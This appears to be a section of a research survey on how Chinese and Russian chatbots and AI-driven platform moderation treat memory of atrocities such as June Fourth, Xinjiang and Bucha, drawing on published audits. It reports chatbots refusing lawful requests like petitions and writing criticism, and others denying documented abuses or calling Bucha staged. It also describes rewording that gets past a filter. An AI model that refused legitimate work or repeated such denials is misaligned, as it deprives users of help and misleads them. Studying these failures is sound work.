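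A model may also be more accurate about an atrocity than about the censorship that followed it. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to true and false statements. A model with 8 billion weights gave a much higher probability to the true statement that the government used troops against civilian protesters in 1989 than to three false alternatives. But it gave a lower probability to the true statement that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China than to a false alternative. The alternatives included a claim that Chinese schools openly discuss it. These are only two examples, but a student given such answers would learn about the killings without learning why so few people in China talk about them.

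### June Fourth, the famine and Xinjiang compared

The three atrocities differ in how much the Chinese government says about them. Pan and Xu distinguish subjects that it tries to suppress completely from subjects on which it suppresses only rival views. The situation of ethnic minorities is of the second kind. The government publishes its own account of Xinjiang, which models can repeat. It publishes much less about June Fourth, which may be why models more often refuse to discuss it.

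Pan and Xu's supporting material ranks subjects by how often the Chinese models refused questions about them. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democracy movements, a category that includes June Fourth and Tank Man. Ethnic issues, which include a question about mass detention in Xinjiang, came second. BaiChuan refused few questions about historical events, the category that includes the Great Leap famine. The order was similar for the other Chinese models.

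The evidence on the famine is the weakest. Pan and Xu's Chinese question used an official name that means "the three years of difficulty" instead of the word "famine", and they classed it as less sensitive. They classed a separate question about the Great Leap Forward as sensitive. Their results and those of Naseh and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to answer questions about the period than questions about June Fourth. But neither team reported whether the answers gave a death toll or held the government's policies responsible. An answer that blamed the weather would badly distort what happened, but it would not count as a refusal.

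On Xinjiang, some chatbots deny the abuses. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. It used more than 100 prompts in mid-2025 or later, from accounts that appeared to be in New York. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation" and described the camps as centres for education and vocational training. Ernie attributed the reports to hostile forces. DeepSeek refused to answer more often than the other two. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same results as questions in Chinese.

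When Reporters Without Borders asked the companies to explain, DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer, while Alibaba said it was working to build "governance capabilities". The organisation gave examples instead of rates, and because it tested public chatbots, its results do not distinguish the effects of the models from those of their filters.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from open-weight models, which the researchers could test without the companies' public chatbots. They showed politically sensitive pictures to seven Chinese and two Western models that can interpret images. One response called a detention facility in Xinjiang a "vocational skills education and training center". Another described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue, the road that runs past Tiananmen Square,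 as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". So some models replace June Fourth with a harmless event instead of refusing to discuss it.

Across all their tests, Yang and colleagues found that 12.9% of the Chinese models' responses advanced the government's narrative, compared with 4.0% for the Western models. These rates came from an AI judge, and the gap was smaller when a second AI model judged the responses. The difference was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When three human experts checked a sample, both AI judges had missed more than half of the responses the experts considered slanted, so the true rates are probably higher. The evidence for an effect of language was stronger, as every model, including the Western ones, produced more of these responses when asked in Chinese.

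Chinese models may be starting to refuse less and distort more. Over four generations of Qwen's image models, the share of responses that followed the official narrative rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. A test that counted only refusals would therefore make Qwen look more open. The cause of the change is uncertain, because the newer models are also larger and the last has a different design.

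This matters particularly for Xinjiang, where the abuses are recent and relatives abroad are still trying to find out what happened to people who disappeared into the camps. A refusal gives them no information. A confident statement that a camp was a training centre could also mislead any lawyer, journalist or official they ask for help. This is an inference, because none of these audits included a question about a missing person.

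### Writing a post or a vigil notice

People remembering an atrocity often write about it in public as well as ask what happened. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would help them do so. It asked 19 models, in English, to write social media posts based on 50 accurate claims critical of China. One was that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests, and another concerned the mass detention of Uyghurs. For comparison, it also used 50 uncontroversial claims, such as "Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics". The table gives the share of requests that produced a post with the claim intact.

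| Model | Developer | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70% | 83% |

Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi, so part of that drop did not come from the model. Quelle and colleagues could not generally separate the effects of filters from those of training, and did not report results for the claim about 1989 on its own.

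GLM 5.2 wrote almost as many posts critical of China as uncontroversial ones, although its developer, Z.ai, is Chinese. Z.ai also developed ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study. Chinese law therefore does not force every developer to train the same restrictions into a model's weights. A company could leave its model fairly open and rely on a filter in its public chatbot, though the study does not show whether Z.ai does this.

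A vigil notice, unlike a post about the past, is meant to get people to gather. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but were much more likely to delete posts that could lead to collective action. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether AI models make the same distinction.

The team wrote 72 political requests involving lawful, nonviolent activities, covering 18 policy subjects such as pensions, the minimum wage and election rules. Some requests asked for help organising others, for example in a petition or a peaceful protest, while others asked for help writing something alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. The team then set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government,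 which made 216 requests. The table gives the share of requests that the models refused when asked in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising others | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% | 60% | 33% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% | 15% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models were DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Kimi, for instance, helped in detail with a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities and recommended official channels. Only the names had changed, so general caution about petitions can't explain the difference. The American models showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

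The Chinese models often refused to help organise people even in support of the government. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a policy, compared with 24% of requests only to write in support of one. For events with no political content, such as a book drive or a blood donation day, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points.

The models also refused 42% of requests to write criticism with no call for mobilisation, a stricter line than the earlier research described. When the team asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of these as involving no mobilisation, so the refusals were not due to a failure to distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues suggest collateral censorship by cautious developers as one possible explanation.

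In Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same as in English, but the gap between requests set in China and abroad was much smaller. In 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones, the models avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. The team describes the Chinese results as preliminary. It does not claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because the experiment measured only how the models behaved.

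None of the requests concerned a vigil or other commemoration, so we can only infer how the models would respond to one. A notice inviting people to light candles in Beijing on 4 June combines a Chinese setting, a call to gather and a subject that these models already avoid. They would probably refuse to write it more often than they would refuse to write a private poem about the dead. Removing all criticism of the government from the notice might not help much, because the models often refused to help organise even the government's supporters.

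The outcome for a June Fourth vigil in Toronto is harder to predict, because the study did not test vigils held abroad over an act of the Chinese state. In the foreign versions of the experiment, both the city and the government were foreign. Chinese communities abroad hold many June Fourth vigils, so this combination would be useful to test.

### Retrained models

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model to answer questions its developer taught it to avoid. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this with R1 and called the result R1 1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 all of their roughly 10,000 questions and found no censored answers.

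But uncensored answers can still be wrong. The team had also obtained full answers from the original R1, and used an OpenAI model to judge whether these or R1 1776's answers were more accurate. It chose the original's answers 58% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. An error like this would damage a memorial text, because people who deny the massacre could use it to cast doubt on the rest of it.

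Retraining may also miss some subjects. Rager and colleagues, cited by Casademunt and colleagues, found refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions even in models that others had tried to free of censorship. A company that retrains a model from a list of topics is most likely to include the best-known atrocities, and could easily leave out a local massacre that few people outside the region have heard of.

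People who open DeepSeek's own app still get the original model rather than Perplexity's retrained version, and most lack the hardware to run a model of this size themselves. Those who can run the retrained version would still need another source for names and testimony that the original never learned, unless the retraining added them.

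## Removal of June Fourth remembrance from Chinese platforms

People can write a poem about the dead or photograph a candle without a chatbot, but to share the result on a Chinese platform, they have to get it past an automated moderation system and perhaps several human censors. Much of what outsiders know about this process comes from leaked documents, which describe what platforms want to remove but not how much memorial speech they actually remove.

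### The leaked instructions

*Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* (Xiao, 2025) reported on more than 230 pages of censorship instructions that industry insiders had passed to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. Chinese social media platforms wrote the instructions for multi-channel networks, companies that manage content creators' accounts, and told them to remove anything that depicted state violence. A creator's management company might therefore delete a tribute before the platform had to.

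The documents include text, images and video for reference. Some of this material shows soldiers firing on civilians, and some contains allegations that students attacked the soldiers. The censors may therefore know more about the massacre than the users whose posts they delete. One employee of ByteDance, which owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, compared the job to "reliving the darkest pages of history every day". The ABC also understands that censors use the material to train AI moderation tools, under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Xiao quotes no document on this point, so this claim is less certain than the others.

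Software first scans every post in a "machine review". If a video becomes popular or matches a sensitive pattern, it enters a "traffic pool" and may then go through up to four levels of human checks. The software looks for visual cues, while people watch for coded language, disguised symbols and odd combinations of emojis. Liu Lipeng, a former Weibo censor, told the ABC that a censor who can't understand a post sends it to a group chat for colleagues to discuss.

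Pressure on platforms and censors encourages collateral censorship, in which they delete too much. One internal memo advised, "Delete first. Review later." The authorities can suspend a platform or shut it down. Some censors must review hundreds of posts an hour while software tracks their speed and accuracy, and they can lose their jobs over a mistake. The government's instructions can also change daily.

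Liu says the industry calls the run-up to the June Fourth anniversary "censorship season", when all staff are on duty. A 2022 Weibo manual classed the massacre as a "sensitive incident" that must "never be shown".

The platforms' tools have probably changed since 2022. TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples, part of a system that uses a language model to label sensitive posts. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the database has 38 categories, ranging from culture and sports to politics, and its exact origin is unknown. Unlike a keyword list, a language model could in principle recognize a veiled reference to the massacre that contained no banned word.

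### Fruit, candles and other codes

In a 2022 training manual, Douyin called the Tank Man photograph a "subversive picture". It also warned censors that an algorithm could flag any image with a similar composition, even one banana and four apples in a line, especially in the first week of June. The fruit stands for one man facing four tanks. Xiao does not report that anyone had posted such a picture, so it may only have been an example for trainees.

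A keyword filter would miss the picture of the fruit because it contains no words. An image-recognition program trained on enough versions of the photograph can learn to detect the arrangement, one object facing a row of similar ones, whatever the objects are. Lennon Chang, a cyber risk expert at Deakin University in Australia, told the ABC that "the algorithm has learned the pattern". Such a program cannot distinguish a tribute from fruit that happens to be laid out the same way.

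When censors remove direct references to June Fourth, mourners switch to coded ones, such as the well-known "May 35th", and often choose words with an innocent everyday meaning. A code only works if other people recognize it, but as it spreads, censors notice it and add it to their filters. The filters then also catch people who use the words in their everyday sense, and mourners look for another code. This cycle has repeated many times.

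A more recent example is the English phrase "It's my duty", which a student cycling to Tiananmen Square in 1989 said to the BBC in a clip that later went viral. Someone learning English could easily ask what the phrase means. When a user asked the chatbot Doubao, it returned an error about a suspected violation of its terms of use, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

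The leaked guidelines also prohibit candles and flowers that people could interpret as commemorative. A censor who followed them strictly in early June would presumably delete some innocent posts about birthday cakes and bouquets. Evidence of how often this happens is poor. IANS's *Report flags expanded digital clampdown in China* (2026) relays an article in a Ugandan outlet, PML Daily, based on screenshots and on accounts from users and former platform staff. It describes filters that caught ordinary words, numbers and images around the 2026 anniversary, but gives no count of the innocent posts affected. It also describes platforms temporarily switching off some social features, and claims that the policing of symbols discouraged people from lighting virtual candles or marking the date in fitness logs, presumably by recording a distance such as 6.4 kilometres.

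Mourners may be able to stay ahead of the filters for some time. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which the more a state represses dissent, the fewer examples of it remain for training an algorithm. Posts from foreign platforms are only a partial substitute, because people abroad write about politics differently. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, therefore advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that censors don't learn new codes from their posts. He also points to the protesters who held up blank sheets of paper against China's COVID-19 restrictions, which the authorities had not foreseen. Liu, the former censor, likewise expects human creativity to beat the software.

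But a code that gets past the censors serves only some of the purposes of memorial speech. Four apples and a banana may comfort someone who already knows the photograph, but a twenty-year-old who has never seen it will learn nothing from them. People also can't use them to name a victim or pass on a witness's testimony.

### The Tank Man photograph in a video generator

Censors can also stop people from making something new from the Tank Man photograph. In 2025 the Chinese company Sand AI released Magi-1, an open-weight model that turns a still image into a video. TechCrunch's *A Chinese AI video startup appears to be blocking politically sensitive images* describes a test of the version on the company's website. The site rejected the Tank Man photograph and other pictures of the 1989 protests, along with images of Xi Jinping, the flag of Taiwan and symbols of Hong Kong's democracy movement.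 All Global News' *Chinese AI Video Startup Blocks Sensitive Images*, an account of the same test, reports that renaming a file made no difference. The filter evidently examined the picture itself.

This filter was part of the online service, so a downloaded copy of Magi-1 would presumably run without it. But the model needs four to eight Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre chips, so for many people the website is the main way to use it.

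There is a reasonable argument for caution with such pictures. A video generator could make Tank Man appear to attack the soldiers, and a convincing fake would help people who deny or distort the massacre. Blocking uploads prevents this, but it also stops someone who wants to make a short clip for a memorial. Historical accuracy is unlikely to have been the company's main concern, because it also blocked images such as Taiwan's flag, which don't pose the same risk.

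Other Chinese services have been less strict about similar pictures. In 2024 a researcher at the China Media Project asked the chatbot Yayi for a picture of a line of tanks on a city road, and it produced one. The picture showed the tanks but gave no sign of what they had done, and he noted that such a picture is not informative.

### What AI adds to older censorship

Chinese censors removed images of this kind before they had AI. Liu recalls that they had to flag any objects lined up like the tanks. AI has mainly changed how much they can check and how quickly. Law explains that platforms adopted it because China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, far too many for human reviewers to keep up with. Software can scan text, photographs and videos as people upload them, so a platform can block a tribute before anyone sees it.

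Automated removal can also be hard to notice. Law gives an example from September 2025, after a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. A user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message disappeared from the sender's phone but stayed on their computer, and the colleague never received it. This example is based on two users' accounts and does not concern June Fourth, but a message between two mourners could disappear in the same way.

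Instead of removing a post, platforms sometimes shadow-ban it, leaving it visible only to its author and a small group of other users. Someone whose poem for the dead is shadow-banned may conclude that nobody cared enough to reply.

AI has not replaced the human censors, who still decide ambiguous cases. Law considers it unclear whether AI has lowered China's overall spending on public security.

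People can also use AI to harass those who commemorate the massacre. Human Rights in China reports that after Apple Peiqing Ni, an activist in Britain, posted about Tiananmen commemorations on X, automated accounts flooded her with AI-generated images that portrayed her as a drug addict and a victim of street violence. X's automated systems at first found no violation of its rules, and the company suspended the account responsible only after the *Guardian* asked about it.

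### The families of the dead

Moritsugu and Leung (2026), in *Police warn families of Tiananmen crackdown dead not to visit graves*, report that police told relatives of the victims they could not go to a Beijing cemetery on the anniversary in June 2026. Their source, who had knowledge of the matter, asked not to be named for fear of retribution. Beijing's police did not respond to a request for comment.

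For more than 30 years, the authorities had let relatives from the Tiananmen Mothers, a group of victims' families, visit the graves and read memorial statements aloud while police watched. Amnesty International called the ban on this small ceremony "heartless".

The group still issued its annual appeal, which 107 people signed. They demanded a full account of what happened, compensation, and legal action against those responsible. One member, Zhang Xianling, spoke in a video of "eternal remembrance of our family members". The video appeared on Facebook, which China blocks, so it was harder to watch in China than abroad.

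The United States, the European Union and Britain publicly marked the anniversary. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "no amount of censorship can erase the past". Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, dismissed his words as a smear on the country's political system and urged the United States to stop using "so-called democracy and human rights" as a pretext for interfering in China's internal affairs. As Moritsugu and Leung report it, her reply did not explain why relatives should stay away from the graves.

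### The end of Hong Kong's vigil

For three decades, the Hong Kong Alliance in Support of Patriotic Democratic Movements of China organised a candlelight vigil in a city park every June. It was the only large-scale public commemoration of the massacre in China, according to Leung's *2 organizers of Hong Kong's Tiananmen vigils convicted in national security case* (2026). Tens of thousands of people usually came. EEAS's *Hong Kong* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, puts past attendance at more than 100,000.

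The authorities banned the vigil in 2020, at first because of COVID-19, and have not allowed it since. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong the same year. In September 2021 prosecutors charged three of the Alliance's leaders, Lee Cheuk-yan, Chow Hang-tung and Albert Ho, with inciting subversion. Ho pleaded guilty, and on 21 August 2026 three judges convicted Lee, Chow and the Alliance.

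On 11 September, the court sentenced Chow to seven years and three months in prison, Lee to seven years, and Ho to five years and two months, according to Leung's *Hong Kong court sentences 3 Tiananmen vigil organizers to prison* (2026). The court also fined the Alliance HK$1.5 million, according to Chen's *'Hong Kong Alliance' fined HK$1.5m, three former leaders jailed* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Lee's wife said he would appeal. Chow appealed both her conviction and her sentence on 5 October, and the court had not set a hearing date by 7 October, according to The Witness' *支聯會案 鄒幸彤提定罪及判刑上訴 被裁煽顛罪成判囚7年3個月* (2026).

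The case depended on the meaning of the Alliance's slogan "end one-party dictatorship". The judges interpreted it as a call to overthrow or undermine the Communist Party's leadership, which China's constitution protects. They accepted that the case involved no violence or threats and that the Alliance had never proposed a specific method or timetable. The defence had argued that the slogan meant letting people choose their leaders, and that the Alliance had not asked anyone to break the law.

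Accounts of the judgment differ on how far the vigils themselves were part of the offence. According to The Standard's *High Court convicts Tiananmen vigil group of inciting subversion* (2026), the judges found that the defendants broke the law by repeatedly and peacefully using the slogan, not through their other political actions or beliefs. On that reading, a vigil without the slogan might still be legal. But Hivos (2026) reports that the court included the vigils in the Alliance's unlawful programme and said they "objectively escalated hostile sentiment". Urania Chiu, a law lecturer at Oxford Brookes University, told Leung that the court was ready to treat the offence as serious merely because reminding people of past atrocities might stir up hostility to the state. If she is right, an accurate and peaceful commemoration could count as a threat to national security.

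The authorities reject this description of the case. The Hong Kong government's press release *Court of First Instance delivers verdict of conviction* cites the court's statement that the defendants were not on trial for their political views. John Lee, the city's leader, accused the Alliance of "planting seeds of hatred" against the Communist Party. Beijing's office for Hong Kong and Macao affairs called the sentences a powerful defence of the constitutional order and criticised Western politicians and media for describing "criminals" as fighters for democracy.

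When Chow tried to read her *Statement to the Court* (2026) at a hearing on 28 August, the judge stopped her after the first few sentences. The full text later appeared online. After the sentencing, her mother joked that she should thank the prosecutors for helping to write the truth about 1989 into the court records.

Leung's reports mention no role for AI in ending the vigil, although Chinese chatbots often refuse to help organise gatherings. The authorities used a ban, a security law and prison sentences. On the anniversary in 2026, police stopped and searched seven people near the park where the vigil used to be held. They took away an activist holding a yellow paper flower. They let go a man carrying flowers and another activist, who said she had bowed 37 times, once for each year since the massacre. Simon Ng, who used to take part in the vigil, went for a walk around the neighbourhood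 instead.

### What people in China know about 1989

Some people who grow up in China learn about the massacre only as adults. Deyu Wang was a young professor there and for many years had no access to the full facts. He gradually learned enough to realize that something was wrong, and later became a human rights advocate. He and Yang Jianli, a survivor of the massacre, tested four chatbots for the Radio Free Asia opinion article *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025).

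Yang and Wang asked each chatbot to introduce "the 1989 Tiananmen Incident" in about 1,000 words. The two American chatbots, ChatGPT and Grok, described a peaceful student-led movement and a brutal crackdown. The two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE, answered that the subject was beyond their current scope and suggested talking about something else. Yang and Wang then wrote to the Chinese chatbots as a parent who wanted to avoid the subject, and asked how to respond to a daughter's question about 1989. Both chatbots refused again, even though the parent shared the censors' aim of keeping the child from the subject.

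The test covered only a few prompts, but it shows what someone in Wang's former position would get from a Chinese chatbot. Users can also lose access for asking. In 2024, the China Media Project's researcher asked Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, what happened on 4 June 1989. Spark claimed not to have learned enough about the subject, and the service then locked the organisation's account for seven days for seeking "sensitive information".

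Evidence about what the wider public knows is mostly anecdotal. Human Rights in China argues that many people too young to remember 1989 have an inaccurate picture of the protests, largely because of deliberate erasure. Its main example is a YouTube programme about June Fourth by Chai Jing, a former journalist at China's state broadcaster. The programme drew nearly half a million views in three days in 2026, and many young viewers wrote that they had not realized how many workers, nurses and other ordinary residents took part. These viewers had apparently heard of a student protest but not of a nationwide movement. But they are not a representative sample, because YouTube is blocked in China and anyone watching there must get around the block.

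Human Rights in China also cites leaked network records from Xinjiang, where traffic to destinations outside China averaged 4% of internet use. The organisation cautions that Xinjiang is the most heavily watched region in the country, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. The figure also measures access to foreign websites and doesn't establish what people know about the massacre.

Neither the ABC nor Human Rights in China measured how much AI moderation has changed public knowledge. Chang's warning that future generations "might not be able to know what happened" is a prediction. Testing it would require comparable surveys from before and after platforms adopted AI, and a way to separate AI's effect from other causes, such as schooling. HRF (2026), a human rights foundation, reports that the protesters' stories are missing from Chinese textbooks too. People who know about the massacre might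 also say they don't when interviewed, since admitting it could seem risky.

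## Russian chatbots on the Bucha killings and Soviet crimes

In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Russian AI assistants would not tell him what had happened in Bucha. Russian troops occupied this town near Kyiv in March 2022, and after they withdrew, Ukrainian authorities found more than 400 bodies. The Russian government claims that Ukraine staged the massacre.

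Fadeyev was speaking at a St Petersburg event on rights in the digital age. He had tried Alice (Alisa in Russian), made by the internet company Yandex, and Marusya, made by the social network VKontakte. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*, neither would answer "What happened in Bucha?" or "Who does Donbas belong to?" (Donbas is a part of eastern Ukraine that Russia claims). ChatGPT had answered, and he was surprised that it gave both sides' views instead of Western propaganda. He said the issue was not censorship but "the nation's attitude to its history".

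Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that on some subjects a mistake could lead to criminal prosecution. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* quotes him as saying, "Avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now." He thought a bad answer would most likely have got the assistant banned. Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, did not want ChatGPT's approach either. He argued that a child should have one answer, so there was no sense in saying that one source blames the Russians for Bucha and another calls it a fake.

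Earlier that month Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging other political questions. Officials were criticising the company for its chatbot's evasiveness, and it also risked legal penalties if the chatbot said the wrong thing. Repeating the government's account was the obvious way to avoid both.

### Laws on the army and on wartime history

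In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia made it a crime to spread knowingly false information about its armed forces, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Courts have treated statements as false when they contradict the Defence Ministry. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a YouTube broadcast about the killings in Bucha. A separate offence, "discrediting" the army, does not require a false statement.

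Other laws restrict speech about the Second World War. Since 2014 the crime of "rehabilitation of Nazism" has included spreading knowingly false information about what the Soviet Union did during the war. In 2016 a court in Perm used this law to fine Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 roubles for sharing an article that stated the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September. A 2021 law bans publicly equating the Soviet leadership's wartime actions with those of Nazi Germany.

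Legislators wrote these laws for human speakers, and it is unclear how a court would apply the word "knowingly" to a chatbot. Press accounts of the 2024 exchange mention no specific law and no case against an AI developer, so Kraynov was describing only a risk. But Russian criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so employees have a personal reason to be cautious. Refusing to answer carries little legal risk, even when the answer would have been lawful. Chinese companies have the same incentive for collateral censorship.

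### Seven questions in three languages

By January 2026 Alice was answering Russian-language questions about the war, mostly with propaganda, according to Policy Genome, a project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi. The project asked Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek seven questions each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions concerned well-documented facts that Russian propaganda disputes, such as who started the war and whether the Bucha massacre was staged.

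According to Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion article in the *Kyiv Independent*, Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of seven answers (86%) in Russian and refused six of seven questions in English. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to Nilsson-Julien's *Russia's war in Ukraine*, an article for Euronews. Respublica, a Lithuanian news site, reports that Alice refused none of the questions in Russian.

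When asked about Bucha in Russian, Alice described the massacre as staged. In English, it first answered accurately that Russian forces were responsible, but seconds later a refusal replaced the text. Samokhodskyi captured this in a screen recording.

He concludes that the system "knows the truth" and that its makers programmed it to hide that truth. The recording supports this for the English answer. The most likely explanation is that the service filters the answer after the model generates it, as with DeepSeek's vanishing answers about June Fourth. But a filter that deletes answers would not explain why Alice, when answering in Russian, called the massacre staged. The model may have learned this claim in post-training or from Russian websites, where the law suppresses other accounts. Yandex may also give it hidden instructions, or the search results it relies on may come mainly from state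 media. The published results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

It is also unclear why an assistant that avoided the subject in 2024 was denying the massacre in 2026. Yandex may have given in to officials who had demanded answers. The company also changed hands in the meantime, when its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors, and its models will have changed too.

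The Western chatbots endorsed no propaganda, and 86% to 95% of their answers were accurate. DeepSeek was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers endorsed propaganda and another was misleading. Samokhodskyi also criticises the Western chatbots for "false balance", because some treated who provoked the war as a matter of perspective. If Fadeyev's 2024 description of ChatGPT's answer about Bucha is correct, that answer had the same fault. Presenting the killing of civilians as one of two competing stories partly helps those who deny it.

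The study asked Alice only seven questions in each language, so one different answer would change Alice's score in that language by 14 percentage points. Samokhodskyi is also campaigning for Ukraine and its allies to respond to what he calls an "information weapon". The recording is strong evidence of what happened on one occasion, but the percentages are better read as a rough indication. All the questions asked for facts, so we don't know whether Alice would help someone write a tribute to the people killed in Bucha.

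### Refusal rates in the Ghent comparison

A much larger study by Noels and colleagues at Ghent University covers politicians rather than atrocities. It compared 14 models from late 2024, including GigaChat, made by the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, which belongs to the model family behind Alice. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure.

| Share of requests refused | GigaChat | YandexGPT |
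|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 7.5% | 11.6% |
| Asked in Russian | 33.5% | 27.0% |
| In Russian, with a stock phrase | 33.2% | 4.0% |
| In Russian, with varied wording | 0.3% | 23.0% |
| About people born in Russia | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| About people born in the United States | 16.0% | 13.4% |

Apart from the two Russian models, no model refused more than 3.4% of the requests in Russian. The refusals most affect people who use the Russian models in Russian. The team suggests that the developers may have adapted their restrictions to a domestic audience.

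The evidence that the models specifically protect Russian figures is weaker, at least for YandexGPT. It refused 28.2% of requests about people born in Asian countries other than China, almost as many as for Russians. Some of these refusals may reflect a lack of information about the person, because the team also counted "don't know" replies as refusals. The team tested YandexGPT 4 Lite, which may contain less factual knowledge than a full-sized model.

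When the Russian models did answer in English, they were not unusually likely to omit crimes. For the 47 Russian-born figures whom at least 80% of the models accused of a crime, GigaChat omitted the accusation in 8.5% of cases and YandexGPT in 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These figures exclude refusals. In Policy Genome's test, Alice gave most of its false answers in Russian, so low omission rates in English are weak evidence of what a Russian reader would see.

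### GigaChat with and without its filter

Noels and colleagues assume that stock phrases indicate a filter and that varied wording indicates post-training. On that assumption, nearly all of GigaChat's refusals in Russian came from a filter, while most of YandexGPT's came from post-training. However, the English answer that Alice withdrew suggests that Yandex also uses a filter.

In January 2025, journalists working on Meduza's *'Certain topics are temporarily restricted'* asked GigaChat what happened on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, and how the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died. The chatbot's filter returned stock notices about possible inaccuracies and misunderstandings. After a second question about Navalny, the chatbot told them to try again in an hour.

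The filter also blocked a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989. But when the journalists asked about the "Tank Man" photograph, GigaChat answered that the Chinese army had used violence against the protesters and caused numerous civilian casualties. It then refused to give a death toll. The model evidently had information about the massacre, but whether users could get it depended on how they worded the question.

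Sberbank has also released an open-weight version of GigaChat, which people can run without the bank's filter. *iva's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick test of this version, GigaChat 3, on 21 questions that are politically sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the questions and analysed the answers. GigaChat refused two questions in English and three in Russian. Three of its Russian answers showed a pro-Russian bias, the same number as for GPT-4o. When iva put a similar set of questions about China to a downloadable Qwen model, 19 of its 21 answers in each language favoured the Chinese government.

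Three refusals out of 21 is 14%, less than half of GigaChat's refusal rate in the Ghent study. If the restrictions were in the model's weights, iva's questions would probably have drawn a higher refusal rate than the Ghent study's, because all of them were sensitive, whereas many of the politicians in the Ghent study were not. This suggests that most of GigaChat's restrictions are in the service around the model. Someone who ran a copy of the model to prepare an exhibition about the war might therefore get answers that the public chatbot withholds.

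This conclusion is tentative because the two tests used different generations of GigaChat and different questions, and iva's test was informal and small. The only example question iva gives is not about an atrocity. The downloadable model also has 702 billion weights, far too many for a home computer.

### The Holodomor, Katyn and the Great Terror

None of these tests includes results on how Russian chatbots describe the main Soviet atrocities. These include the Holodomor, the famine of 1932 and 1933 that killed millions of people in Soviet Ukraine; the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, when the secret police shot roughly 700,000 people; and the Katyn massacre of 1940, when they murdered about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners. Noels and colleagues mention Stalin only to illustrate what an omission would look like. The tests therefore provide no direct evidence of whether Russian chatbots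 suppress the memory of these crimes or describe them honestly.

In June 2026 the Estonian Language Institute released a related benchmark. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) explains that it ranks dozens of models by how well they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. A model that scores high may not describe atrocities well, because it could avoid taking Russia's position by avoiding the subject altogether.

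In 2010 the Russian parliament acknowledged that Stalin had ordered the Katyn killings, and in 2017 President Vladimir Putin opened a monument in Moscow to the victims of Soviet repression. Russian officials accept that the famine happened but deny that it was a genocide against Ukrainians. A chatbot that followed the official line would therefore have less reason to refuse questions about these events than questions about Bucha. It might mention the dead but play down who was responsible, or present the famine as a hardship that all Soviet peoples shared equally.

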